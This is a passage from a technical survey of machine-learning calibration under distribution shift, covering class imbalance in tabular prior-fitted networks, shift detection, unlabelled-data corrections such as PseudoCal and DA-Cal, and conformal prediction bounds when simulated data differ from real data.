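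The correction that worked best fits this explanation. McDowell and colleagues chose the rare class whenever its predicted probability exceeded its share of the context, rather than 0.5. This is the right rule for a calibrated model that moves from an unbalanced context to a balanced test set. The table shows the results for contexts with 5% to 30% of rows in the rare class.

| Correction | Average accuracy over the two classes | Accuracy on the worse class |
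|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Lower threshold for the rare class | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Delete rows of the common class | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Repeat rows of the rare class | 62.1% | 25.9% |

Repeating rows did more harm than good. McDowell and colleagues think the network fitted the copies too closely. A PFN has learned to treat rows as independent draws, so ten copies of one row act as strong evidence that the rare class occurs only at that row's feature values.

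### Too few predicted defaults

The credit comparison is a better test of whether PFNs favour the majority class, because its context and test rows come from the same portfolio. Defaulters were the minority in all 14 datasets, making up 22.1% of borrowers on average. Baesens and colleagues compared the actual default rate in each dataset with the average predicted probability.

TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. If its errors were equally likely to be in either direction, the chance of this would be 1 in 16,384. TabICLv2 predicted too few in 13 datasets, and its average shortfall over all 14 was 0.68 points. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points on average, so the way the team prepared the data is unlikely to be the cause. CatBoost predicted 1.27 points too many.

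A shortfall of 1.42 points means 142 more defaults than predicted in every 10,000 loans. This matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a bank that uses the predictions to set aside money for losses would set aside too little. Baesens and colleagues note that banks normally estimate portfolio default rates in a separate step, and that Platt scaling or isotonic regression could correct the probabilities. An average also doesn't show whether the error is the same for safe and risky borrowers.

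### Images, text and sound as tables

A pretrained network called an encoder can turn an image, a text or a recording into a list of numbers, which can serve as a row in a table. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with eight conventional classifiers on such rows. They ran 22,820 tests on 14 datasets with 11 encoders. TabPFN had the best average rank for log loss and ECE, while logistic regression was very slightly ahead on accuracy.

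The table gives average results with ten classes, 100 labelled examples of each, and 96 columns.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 90.5% | 0.031 | 0.287 |
| TabICLv2 | 91.3% | 0.019 | 0.254 |
| TabDPT | 91.4% | 0.019 | 0.253 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.8% | 0.037 | 1.727 |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 0.069 | 0.581 |
| Linear support vector machine | 88.5% | 0.088 | 0.399 |

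TabDPT works like TabPFN and TabICLv2 but was trained on real tables, and it did no better than TabICLv2, which was trained on artificial ones. The nearest-neighbour method has nearly as low an ECE as TabPFN but six times the log loss. It assigns zero probability to any class absent from the five closest examples, which adds an extremely large log loss when that class is the correct one.

Temperature scaling was enough to bring the conventional classifiers' ECE to about the same level as unscaled TabPFN's, though their log loss was still higher. It also improved TabPFN, so TabPFN's original probabilities were not perfect. With only five labelled examples per class, TabPFN was 74.2% accurate, compared with 78.7% for logistic regression.

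TabPFN's advantage was much larger in one test on spoken digits. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an audio encoder and its output layer on 50 recordings of each digit. The output layer was right about 98% of the time but never more than 25% confident, which gave an ECE of 0.795. Replacing it with TabPFN lowered the ECE to 0.009. The output layer was underconfident because training stopped too early, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE almost as much, to 0.016.

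TabPFN's prediction sets were large despite its low ECE. With adaptive prediction sets and a coverage target of 90%, they held 5.5 of the ten labels on average and contained the correct label in 99.7% of cases. The threshold was almost 1, as in the search-and-rescue arena, so the method kept adding unlikely labels. Including the last label only some of the time reduced the average to about 1.4 labels, with 91.4% coverage.

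In all these tests, the labelled examples and the new ones came from the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that encoders do the difficult processing and produce a fairly simple table, but they did not test this explanation.

### When real tables are unlike the artificial ones

Hülskamp and colleagues divide a PFN's error on real tables into three parts. *Context error* arises because a limited number of labelled rows can't fully identify the process that generated the data, so even an exact Bayesian calculation would have this error. *Amortisation error* is the difference between the network and that exact calculation. *Prior error* arises when real tables differ from the artificial ones. Training on more artificial tables reduces only the amortisation error.

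The credit comparison suggests that the choice of artificial tables matters. TabPFN-3 ranked first, while the original TabPFN and another PFN, Mitra, were among the weakest methods. All three trained only on artificial tables, but TabPFN-3 has both a richer generator and a different network design, and either could explain the improvement. Adding real tables to the training doesn't guarantee better results. Real-TabPFN, an older TabPFN version trained further on real tables, ranked in the middle, as did the version it was built on.

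It is also hard to tell in advance whether a generator suits a given real table. Hülskamp and colleagues report that several recent attempts to predict performance from the distance between artificial and real tables had limited success. Distance may predict performance poorly because a network can sometimes handle tables that its generator could never produce.

### Detecting harmful shifts

PFNs also learn to expect that the labelled rows and the new rows come from the same process. A hospital that uses last year's patients as context for this year's may break that assumption. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose a test called CALD that looks for harmful changes without needing labels for the new rows:

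1. Set aside some labelled rows from the original population as *anchors*, and keep them out of the context.
2. Take a batch of 128 other rows from the original population and record the PFN's predictions for them.
3. Train a copy of the PFN's final layers for 50 steps to predict the anchors correctly while abandoning its original predictions for the batch.
4. Record the log loss on the anchors, restore the original weights, and repeat with other batches until there are 50 results.
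5. Do the same with a batch of new rows, and raise an alarm if the anchor loss is below the lowest 5% of those results.

A low loss is a warning sign that the batch differs from the anchors. The network can change its predictions for a different batch and still get the anchors right, but it can't easily do this when the batch resembles them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets, seven ordinary tables and seven made from image or text features. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table shows their average results for CALD and for a much simpler monitor that uses only the model's confidence. Both were set to a false-alarm rate of 5% on data with no shift.

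| Monitor | Alarm rate, seven harmful shifts | Share of batches with no alarm, seven harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICLv2 | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN-2.5 | 77% | 47% |
| Confidence only | 95% | 45% |

On average, CALD with TabICLv2 was no better than plain confidence at catching harmful shifts, but it raised fewer false alarms. Results varied widely between datasets. On tissue images from a different hospital, CALD caught 19% of shifted batches with TabPFN and 100% with TabICLv2. On a bank-marketing dataset, both versions raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches, although accuracy fell by only 4.4 points.

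False alarms are hard to avoid without labels. Accuracy changes only if rows become more or less common in the regions where the model makes mistakes, but CALD also reacts to changes elsewhere. The proof that CALD detects shifts covers only extreme ones, and the proof's conditions did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the team checked them.

A separate guarantee keeps the false alarm rate on unshifted data below about 7% with 50 calibration batches. It applies only if users fix the settings beforehand, but in the main tests, one setting was chosen using data known to have shifted. Average results were reportedly similar with a fixed setting.

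CALD is not designed to detect label shift or a change in the relation between columns and labels. It compares new rows only with the original population, not with the artificial tables used in training. A real table unlike anything the generator could produce would therefore rarely set off an alarm if its old and new rows resembled each other.

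## What can unlabelled real measurements add?

CALD can miss a change in the relation between columns and labels, as can every other method that uses unlabelled real data. Such data are usually easy to collect, since a camera or a diffractometer can record thousands of measurements without anyone labelling them. They show how real inputs differ from simulated ones, but using them to correct a model's confidence requires an assumption about the labels.

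### One set of readings, three explanations

Suppose an instrument gives only two readings, high and low, and a model uses them to tell compound A from compound B. In the simulator, the compounds are equally common, and the reading is high for 90% of A samples and 30% of B samples. A perfectly trained model predicts A with confidence 0.75 when the reading is high and B with confidence 0.875 when it is low. In the simulator, 60% of readings are high, but on the real instrument only 42% are. The table shows three possible reasons.

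| Explanation | High readings that are A | Low readings that are B | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: each reading means what it did in the simulator | 75% | 87.5% | 82% |
| Label shift: only 20% of real samples are A | 43% | 97% | 74% |
| Conditional shift: the sensor records 30% of high readings as low | 75% | 68% | 71% |

Under all three explanations, exactly 42% of readings are high. The model's average confidence is 82% in each case, so it is calibrated under covariate shift and overconfident by 8 or 11 points under the other two. Collecting more readings would give a more precise estimate of the 42% but would not show which explanation is true. A method that estimates accuracy from the readings alone must produce the same estimate in all three cases, so it will be at least 5 points off in one of them.

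Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove the general result that even someone who knows the simulator's joint distribution and the real distribution of inputs perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $p_{\text{real}}(y \mid x)$. The proof considers a yes-or-no problem with two possible versions of $p_{\text{real}}(y \mid x)$, and a classifier that answers "no" wherever the first version makes "yes" more likely than the second does, and "yes" wherever it makes "yes" less likely. This classifier makes more errors under the first version, although the distribution of inputs is the same under both.

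The result concerns classifiers in general, and a particular one may be equally accurate under both versions. Garg and colleagues' claim that covariate shift and label shift give different error rates for every classifier in their example rests on a sign error. In the earlier example of two minerals with readings around +1 and −1, changing the mix of readings leaves accuracy at 84% under either assumption, but the probability of each mineral at a given reading still depends on which assumption holds.

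Prediction sets have the same limit. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) considers methods that guarantee coverage of $1-\alpha$ whatever the real labels are. The guarantee must hold even if the labels are random and unrelated to the inputs. In that case, a set's probability of containing the true label equals the share of all labels it includes, so with 100 labels and a 90% target, the sets must hold 90 labels on average. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends stating the assumed kind of shift before choosing a method, and using a label-free method only if that assumption has been verified.

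### Weighting simulated examples

Under covariate shift, simulated examples have the right labels but occur in the wrong proportions. Giving each one the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}$$

corrects the proportions, so that for any loss, including log loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\text{loss}(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[w(x)\,\text{loss}(x,y)].$$

Pampari and Ermon fit Platt scaling and temperature scaling this way, on weighted simulated examples.

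Nobody knows the two densities for images or diffraction patterns, but we can estimate their ratio by training a second classifier on equal numbers of simulated and real inputs to predict which are real. If the classifier gives an input a probability $d$ of being real, that input's weight is $d/(1-d)$.

For example, suppose a model's confidence is always 0.9. It is right on 92% of evenly lit renders and 60% of renders with glare. Of 1,000 held-out renders, 900 are evenly lit and 100 have glare. Half of the real photographs have glare.

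| | Share of renders | Share of photographs | $d$ | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly lit | 90% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 92% |
| Glare | 10% | 50% | 0.83 | 5 | 60% |

Without weights, the model's accuracy is 89%, so its confidence of 0.9 looks about right. With weights, its accuracy is 76%, which is also its accuracy on the photographs if glare reduces accuracy by the same amount there.

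Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few examples now count for much more than the rest. The *effective sample size* measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here it is 360, so the 1,000 weighted renders are worth about as much as 360 unweighted ones.

Suppose the second classifier can separate renders from photographs almost perfectly. Only 10 of the 1,000 renders look like photographs, and 99% of photographs look like those 10. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 99, the other 990 get about 0.01 each, and the effective sample size falls to 10. If the model were right on 8 of those 10, its accuracy on real photographs could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. The weights also become unreliable, because raising $d$ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the weight.

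*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) bounds the harm from badly estimated weights. If no weight exceeds $M$, the bound includes the second classifier's mean squared error multiplied by $(M+1)^4$. This factor is about 1,300 when $M$ is 5, and 100 million when $M$ is 99. The bound is a worst case, but it explains why the paper's method, TransCal, is designed to keep the largest weights down. TransCal then chooses the temperature that gives the lowest weighted ECE.

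If real inputs lie outside the simulator's support, weighting cannot work, because there are no similar simulated examples to weight. This is probably close to the case for the generated pictures of cats and bears, which a classifier could distinguish from photographs almost perfectly. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) tries to avoid the problem by training the network to produce features that are hard to tell apart in the two datasets, then weighting by those features. As with the aligned summaries in simulation-based inference, similar features can still mean different things in the two datasets.

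### Correcting for new class frequencies

Simulators often generate classes in equal numbers for convenience, so label shift is common. Under pure label shift, the model confuses the classes at the same rates in reality as in simulation. The frequencies of its answers on unlabelled real data then reveal the frequencies of the classes:

$$\Pr_{\text{real}}(\hat{Y}=j) = \sum_i \Pr_{\text{sim}}(\hat{Y}=j \mid Y=i)\; p_{\text{real}}(Y=i).$$

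This gives one equation for each class, and solving these equations is called *black-box shift estimation*. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) notes that the confusion rates come entirely from held-out source data, which here means simulated data. In the example with two compounds, the model classifies 90% of A samples and 30% of B samples as A. If it classifies 42% of real readings as A and $\pi$ is the true share of A among them, then $0.9\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.42$, so $\pi = 0.2$.

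The corrected probabilities follow from Bayes' rule:

$$p_{\text{real}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{sim}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{real}}(y)}{p_{\text{sim}}(y)}.$$

For a high reading, the odds of A fall from 3:1 to 3:4, so its probability drops from 0.75 to 0.43. B is now the more likely answer for both readings. Always answering "B" would be right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the original answers.

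A weak classifier makes the estimated class frequencies very noisy. With 100 real readings, the observed 42% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Solving for $\pi$ divides this by the difference between the two confusion rates, 0.6, which gives a standard error of 8 points. If the model answered "A" for 55% of A samples and 45% of B samples, the difference would be only 0.1 and the standard error would be about 50 points.

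An older method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the model's probabilities instead of only its answers. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes it as follows:

1. Start with the class frequencies from the training data.
2. Use the current frequencies to correct the probabilities for every real measurement.
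3. Average the corrected probabilities over all real measurements to get new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

In the example, the estimated share of A falls from 0.50 to 0.39, then to 0.32, and settles at 0.20. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) notes that this method assumes the classifier is well calibrated on the labelled data. Temperature scaling may not be enough to ensure that. In the 2019 paper's tests on photographs of animals and vehicles, the average predicted frequency of each class still differed systematically from its true frequency after temperature scaling.

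Label-shift correction does harm when its assumption is wrong. If the sensor had recorded 30% of high readings as low, the correction would still estimate the share of A at 20%, although the true share was 50%. For a high reading, it would lower the probability of A from a correct 0.75 to 0.43. For a low reading, it would raise the probability of B to 0.97, although the correct value was 0.68. The estimate occasionally shows that the assumption is wrong. If only 25% of real readings were high, the estimated share of A would be negative, so label shift could not be the whole explanation.

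### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate accuracy, called average thresholded confidence. They use held-out training-domain data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. The share of new predictions above the threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new data. For example, if 90% of predictions on simulated data are correct and 90% have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 75% of predictions on real data are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. Comparing this estimate with the average confidence on real data gives a rough check for overconfidence.

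On new versions of the ImageNet photographs, one variant's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points when average confidence was used as the estimate. When the new photographs showed unfamiliar subtypes of the training classes, such as new breeds of dog, the method's average error rose to between 7 and 18 points. None of the tests involved a model trained in simulation.

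The threshold gives the correct accuracy on new data only if the number of right answers below it still equals the number of wrong answers above it. An instrument that doubles every reading breaks this equality. In the two-mineral example, the true accuracy is 84%, but the method would estimate 92%. This estimate matches the model's average confidence, so a user would see no sign of overconfidence.

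### A labelled stand-in for real data

The most obvious way to fit a temperature without labels is to treat the model's own answers on real data as the true labels. This pushes every confidence towards 1, because every answer then counts as right and the log loss is lowest when every confidence is 1. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) tried this on nine networks in *PseudoCal*, and it raised the ECE on all of them, in one case from 0.10 to 0.47.

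PseudoCal instead creates examples that the network can get wrong:

1. Run the network on the unlabelled real images and record its answers.
2. Pick two images with different answers and blend them pixel by pixel, 65% of one and 35% of the other. This kind of blending is called *mixup*.
3. Label the blend with the network's answer for the 65% image.
4. Run the network on many such blends and fit a temperature to the results as usual.

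The network tends to keep its answer when the 65% image is a clear case, and to change it when that image is close to the boundary between two classes. If images near the boundary are also the ones it most often gets wrong, the blends will have roughly the same pattern of confidence and errors as the real images. This *cluster assumption* replaces the assumption of covariate shift. It can also fail, and because PseudoCal never uses a true label, it would fit the same temperature to the same images whatever they really showed.

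Blend ratios closer to 50:50 produce more errors and a higher temperature. Ratios between 60:40 and 70:30 worked best in tests with known labels, but a user without labels cannot check whether they suit a new problem.

Hu and colleagues tested several corrections on VisDA, a benchmark with about 152,000 synthetic and 55,000 real images of 12 kinds of object. The six networks had already trained on the unlabelled real images, so they were not zero-shot.

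| Correction | Average ECE on real images |
|---|---|
| None | 0.162 |
| Ensemble | 0.140 |
| Weighting with matched features (the 2020 method above) | 0.138 |
| Temperature fitted on synthetic images | 0.127 |
| TransCal | 0.072 |
| PseudoCal | 0.045 |

They also applied PseudoCal to street-scene networks that had never trained on images of real streets, a true zero-shot test, with less impressive results. For a network trained on images from the game, PseudoCal lowered the ECE from 0.079 to 0.057, but an ordinary temperature fitted on game images lowered it to 0.046 and an ensemble to 0.027. For a network trained on SYNTHIA, PseudoCal did best, lowering the ECE from 0.231 to 0.160, which is still high. These figures are calculated with every pixel weighted equally, so they are not comparable with the class-averaged ones for the same datasets.

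None of these methods worked well under a larger shift. Dong and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. One network had an ECE of 0.81 on the photographs. TransCal lowered it to 0.73, PseudoCal to 0.65, and Dong and colleagues' own method to 0.38, whereas training with a calibration loss on labelled photographs lowered it to 0.01. Dong and colleagues' method retrains the network so that handwritten and photographed digits with the same confidence also have the same average probability of being classified correctly. An extra output layer estimates that probability, but it was trained on the labels of the handwritten digits, so its estimates may also be wrong on photographs.

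### When networks train on their own answers

PseudoCal and TransCal change only the temperature, so a model that uses them can remain zero-shot. Other methods retrain the network on unlabelled real images, usually by self-training, so the model is no longer zero-shot.

Self-training can reinforce confident errors. Suppose a network mistakes pavement for road with a confidence of 0.95. Self-training typically relies most on confident answers, so "road" becomes the training label for those pixels. The loss on them then falls only if the network becomes even more confident that they are road. The image is unlabelled, so there is no true label to correct the mistake.

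*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) found that self-training improved calibration on some datasets and harmed it on others, and that adding mixup to the last step helped in both cases. Among domain adaptation methods more generally, the TransCal paper found that the more accurate ones tended to have a higher ECE on pictures of everyday objects. On street scenes, however, adaptation lowered the ECE of every network that Li and colleagues tested, for example from 0.181 to 0.104 in the MIC set-up.

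ECE can fall even as a network becomes more overconfident in its remaining mistakes. *AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two street-scene networks adapted from the game to real photographs. The more accurate one had the lower ECE, 0.029 compared with 0.053, but it was more overconfident on the pixels it got wrong, where its calibration error was 0.82 compared with 0.78.

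### AugCal

AugCal, the method in that paper, makes two changes to an existing adaptation method. It replaces the synthetic training images with strongly altered versions, for example with different colours or textures, which brings their features measurably closer to those of real images. It also adds a penalty to the training loss for each batch of altered images:

$$\text{penalty} = \bigl|\,\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}\,\bigr|.$$

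The argument for combining them assumes covariate shift. The average calibration loss on real images is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[w(x)^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[\text{loss}^2]}.$$

Altering the images is meant to reduce the first factor, and the penalty is meant to reduce the second. The first factor is about 2.8 in the glare example and 98 in the nearly separable one. If the root-mean-square loss on synthetic images were 0.02, the limit would be 0.03 in the glare example and 0.20 in the other. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then replace this product with half the sum of the two factors, which is simpler but much weaker. Because the weights average 1, their mean square is at least 1, so the simpler limit is never below 0.5, even with no shift.

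The measured improvements were modest.

| Adapted network | ECE before | ECE with AugCal |
|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, less accurate network | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| Street scenes, more accurate network | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| VisDA objects | 0.077 | 0.068 |

The less accurate street-scene network improved the most, but its average confidence on wrong pixels stayed at 83%, so its ECE may have fallen largely because it made fewer mistakes. AugCal did make the network's confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

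Chattopadhyay and colleagues also fitted a temperature on held-out VisDA renders, which made calibration on the photographs worse. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, such a temperature helped on average, but not for every network. A temperature fitted on renders can be too low for photographs.

### DA-Cal

Li and colleagues' method, DA-Cal, learns a separate temperature for every pixel, so that it can lower confidence more in a shadow, say, than on a clear stretch of road. A small extra network computes the temperatures from the image and the main network's raw scores. Each round of training works roughly like this:

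1. Use the current temperatures to soften the main network's predictions on synthetic and real images.
2. Train a temporary copy of the main network for one step, with the softened predictions as labels.
3. Test the copy on collages that combine parts of synthetic and real images. The synthetic parts have true labels, and the real parts have the main network's own answers.
4. Adjust the temperatures so that the copy would have done better on the collages.
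5. Train the main network on true synthetic labels, its own answers on real images, and the softened predictions.

Li and colleagues argue that training on predicted probabilities would work as well as training on definite labels if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated. When they trained a network on the raw probabilities, its segmentation score fell from 68.3 to 61.3, which they attribute mainly to poor calibration. However, the equivalence holds for labels drawn at random with the correct probabilities, and self-training uses the single most likely label, which weakens their argument. Even with DA-Cal's temperatures, training on probabilities alone scored 67.5, still slightly below training on definite labels.

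The table adds PseudoCal, DA-Cal and the networks first trained on SYNTHIA to the earlier comparison of class-averaged ECEs for adapted networks in the MIC set-up.

| Correction | First trained on the game | First trained on SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| Temperature fitted on synthetic images | 0.079 | 0.136 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 | 0.106 |
| PseudoCal | 0.060 | 0.123 |
| PseudoCal with a temperature for each pixel | 0.056 | 0.119 |
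| DA-Cal | 0.046 | 0.082 |
| Network trained on labelled real streets, no correction | 0.059 | 0.059 |

DA-Cal had the lowest ECE of the corrections in both cases. When trained on the game, it also had a lower ECE than the network trained on labelled real street images, which had not been recalibrated. DA-Cal's per-pixel temperatures seem to explain little of its advantage, since adding them to PseudoCal lowered the ECE by only 0.004 in each case. DA-Cal also retrains the main network, whereas PseudoCal and temperature scaling adjust the outputs of a finished one, so part of its lead may come from a better network.

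Only the synthetic parts of the collages have true labels. If the network confidently labels wet pavement as road in every street photograph, the collages will contain the same mistake, and temperatures that lower its confidence on wet pavement will look worse in step 3.

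## Can conformal prediction guarantee coverage on real data?

A temperature fitted without real labels may be badly wrong, and nothing in the method limits the error. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage, but only if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, and renders and photographs are not. The more the model's errors differ between the two, the further coverage on photographs can fall below the guaranteed level.

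### The proof and the step that fails

Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the held-out scores and $S_{n+1}$ the score of the new case's true answer. The threshold $\tau$ is the $k$-th smallest held-out score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, and the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \tau$. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof, which runs as follows if no scores tie:

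1. $S_{n+1} \le \tau$ exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores.
2. If the scores are exchangeable, $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks.
3. The probability of coverage is therefore $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

The first step holds for any list of numbers, but the second fails when the held-out cases are simulated and the new case is real. If the model makes larger errors on real data, $S_{n+1}$ tends to rank near the top of the list, and the prediction set misses the true answer too often.

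### How far coverage can fall

Let $P$ be the distribution of scores on simulated data and $Q$ their distribution on real data. The *total variation distance* between them, $\text{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. "The score is at most $\tau$" is one such event, so for any threshold

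$$Q(S \le \tau) \ge P(S \le \tau) - \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

The threshold depends only on the held-out cases. If the new case is independent of them, averaging over the possible thresholds gives

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(\text{covered}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

In the earlier example of an instrument with twice the simulated noise, the distance between the simulated and real error sizes is 0.32. The bound guarantees that a 90% interval covers at least 58% of true values, and the interval actually covers 59%.

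The bound isn't always this tight, because total variation is measured over all events and coverage depends on only one kind. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is measured only over events of the form "the score is at most $t$". This distance is never larger than total variation and is often much smaller.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that allows the cases to depend on one another and to come from many different distributions. The bound compares the full list of scores before and after the new case trades places with one held-out case. The loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists, averaged over all such swaps. For independent cases, the paper shows that the loss is at most twice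 the average distance between the distributions of a held-out case and the new case, so the simpler bound is tighter when one simulator produced all the held-out data.

### Different images, similar errors

The bound depends only on the scores. Any event defined by the score is also defined by the input and its label, so the distance between scores can't exceed the distance between the full data, and it can be much smaller. In the earlier example, the renderer produces only even pixel values and the camera only odd ones, so the distance between the images is 1. If the network makes the same errors on both, the distance between the scores is 0 and the guarantee still holds in full.

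Barber and colleagues explain that a score is a single number, so it leaves out most of what distinguishes two complicated datasets, especially changes in features that the model ignores. In one of their examples, the inputs to a linear regression depend on the order in which they arrive. The distance between the original and swapped data stays well above zero, while the distance between their scores shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. A classifier's ability to separate renders from photographs perfectly is therefore not evidence that coverage will collapse.

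Computing the real scores requires real labels. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that estimating total variation is impractical without knowing the densities, and proposes other bounds that use unlabelled data. Barber and colleagues note that the bound doesn't show whether coverage will be too low or too high. If the new data are nothing like the old data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

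### Weighting the held-out scores

Under covariate shift, weights can replace the failed second step. Suppose someone shuffles the $n$ simulated cases and the real one, so that we no longer know which is real. The chance that it is case $i$ is proportional to $p_{\text{real}}(x_i)$ times the simulated densities of all the others. With $w(x) = p_{\text{real}}(x)/p_{\text{sim}}(x)$, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{case } i \text{ is the real one}) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)}.$$

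If all the weights are equal, this is $1/(n+1)$, as in the original proof. Tibshirani and colleagues turn the formula into *weighted conformal prediction*:

1. Estimate the weights with a second classifier, as before.
2. For each new real input, divide all the weights, including the new input's own, by their sum.
3. Sort the held-out scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score, until the total reaches $1-\alpha$. Use the score at that point as the threshold.
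4. If the total never reaches $1-\alpha$, return every possible answer.

In the earlier glare example, 100 of the 1,000 held-out renders had glare, compared with half of the photographs. Suppose pose errors are always below 5° in even light and spread uniformly from 5° to 15° under glare. The unweighted 90% threshold is then about 5°, which covers only half of the photographs. Weighting raises the threshold to about 13° and brings coverage back to about 90%.

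Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five input variables. They resampled the test data to create a covariate shift. On the shifted data, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of cases on average, while intervals with estimated weights covered 91.0%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

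The real inputs must also lie within the simulator's support. In the earlier case, only 10 of 1,000 renders looked like photographs, and each of those 10 had a weight of 99. A new photograph with the same weight has 9% of the total weight, so the 90% threshold is the largest of those 10 renders' errors. At a 95% target, the set has to include every possible pose. The weights can also fail. Even with five columns of data, one type of classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of exactly 1 of being shifted, which made its weight infinite, so the team limited these probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Dolgov considers the method a poor fit for satellite images because renders and photographs barely overlap.

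*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the weights to label shift, using the ratio of real to simulated label frequencies. Neither version corrects for a change in the relation between input and label.

### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Another approach is to assume a limit on the shift and make the sets large enough for the worst case within it. If the total variation distance between simulated and real scores is at most $r$, the bound above suggests aiming for coverage of $1-\alpha+r$ on simulated data. A 90% guarantee then means using the 95% threshold if $r = 0.05$, and including every possible answer in the set if $r$ is 0.1 or more. This makes the correction useless for the instrument with doubled noise, where $r$ is 0.32, although doubling the width of the interval would be enough.

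Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use other measures of distance that don't reach this limit so quickly. One is the chi-squared divergence, the average of $(w-1)^2$ over simulated data, where $w$ is now the ratio of real to simulated density at a given score. Suppose this divergence is at most $\rho$ and a threshold covers a share $\beta$ of simulated cases. The difference between real and simulated coverage is the covariance between $w$ and a variable that is 1 for covered cases and 0 for others. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so real coverage is at least

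$$\beta - \sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

In the glare example, $\rho$ is at most 1.78, and a 90% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.995$, which gives a threshold of about 14.5°. This is larger than the 13° from weighting because it guarantees coverage under every shift of that size, not only the one that occurred.

The chi-squared version breaks down if real errors can be larger than any in simulation. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by limiting two kinds of change. Every score may move by up to $\varepsilon$, and a share $\rho$ of the scores may change by any amount. The safe threshold is then the $1-\alpha+\rho$ quantile of the simulated scores, plus $\varepsilon$. For the instrument that reads too high by $\sigma$, setting $\varepsilon = \sigma$ and $\rho = 0$ widens the 90% interval from $\pm 1.645\sigma$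 to $\pm 2.645\sigma$ and raises its real coverage from 74% to 95%.

All these guarantees depend on the assumed limit. Cauchois and colleagues propose to choose it from the held-out data:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the input, to find the direction in which errors grow fastest.
2. Along that direction, find the group of held-out cases with the worst coverage, considering only groups above a chosen minimum size.
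3. Raise the threshold until it reaches the target coverage in that group, and take the size of shift that this threshold would withstand as the limit.

They call the method heuristic. When the held-out data is simulated, the method can detect only the variation that the simulator includes. If the renderer never produces hard glare, for example, the data has no difficult group of glare images from which to learn the limit.

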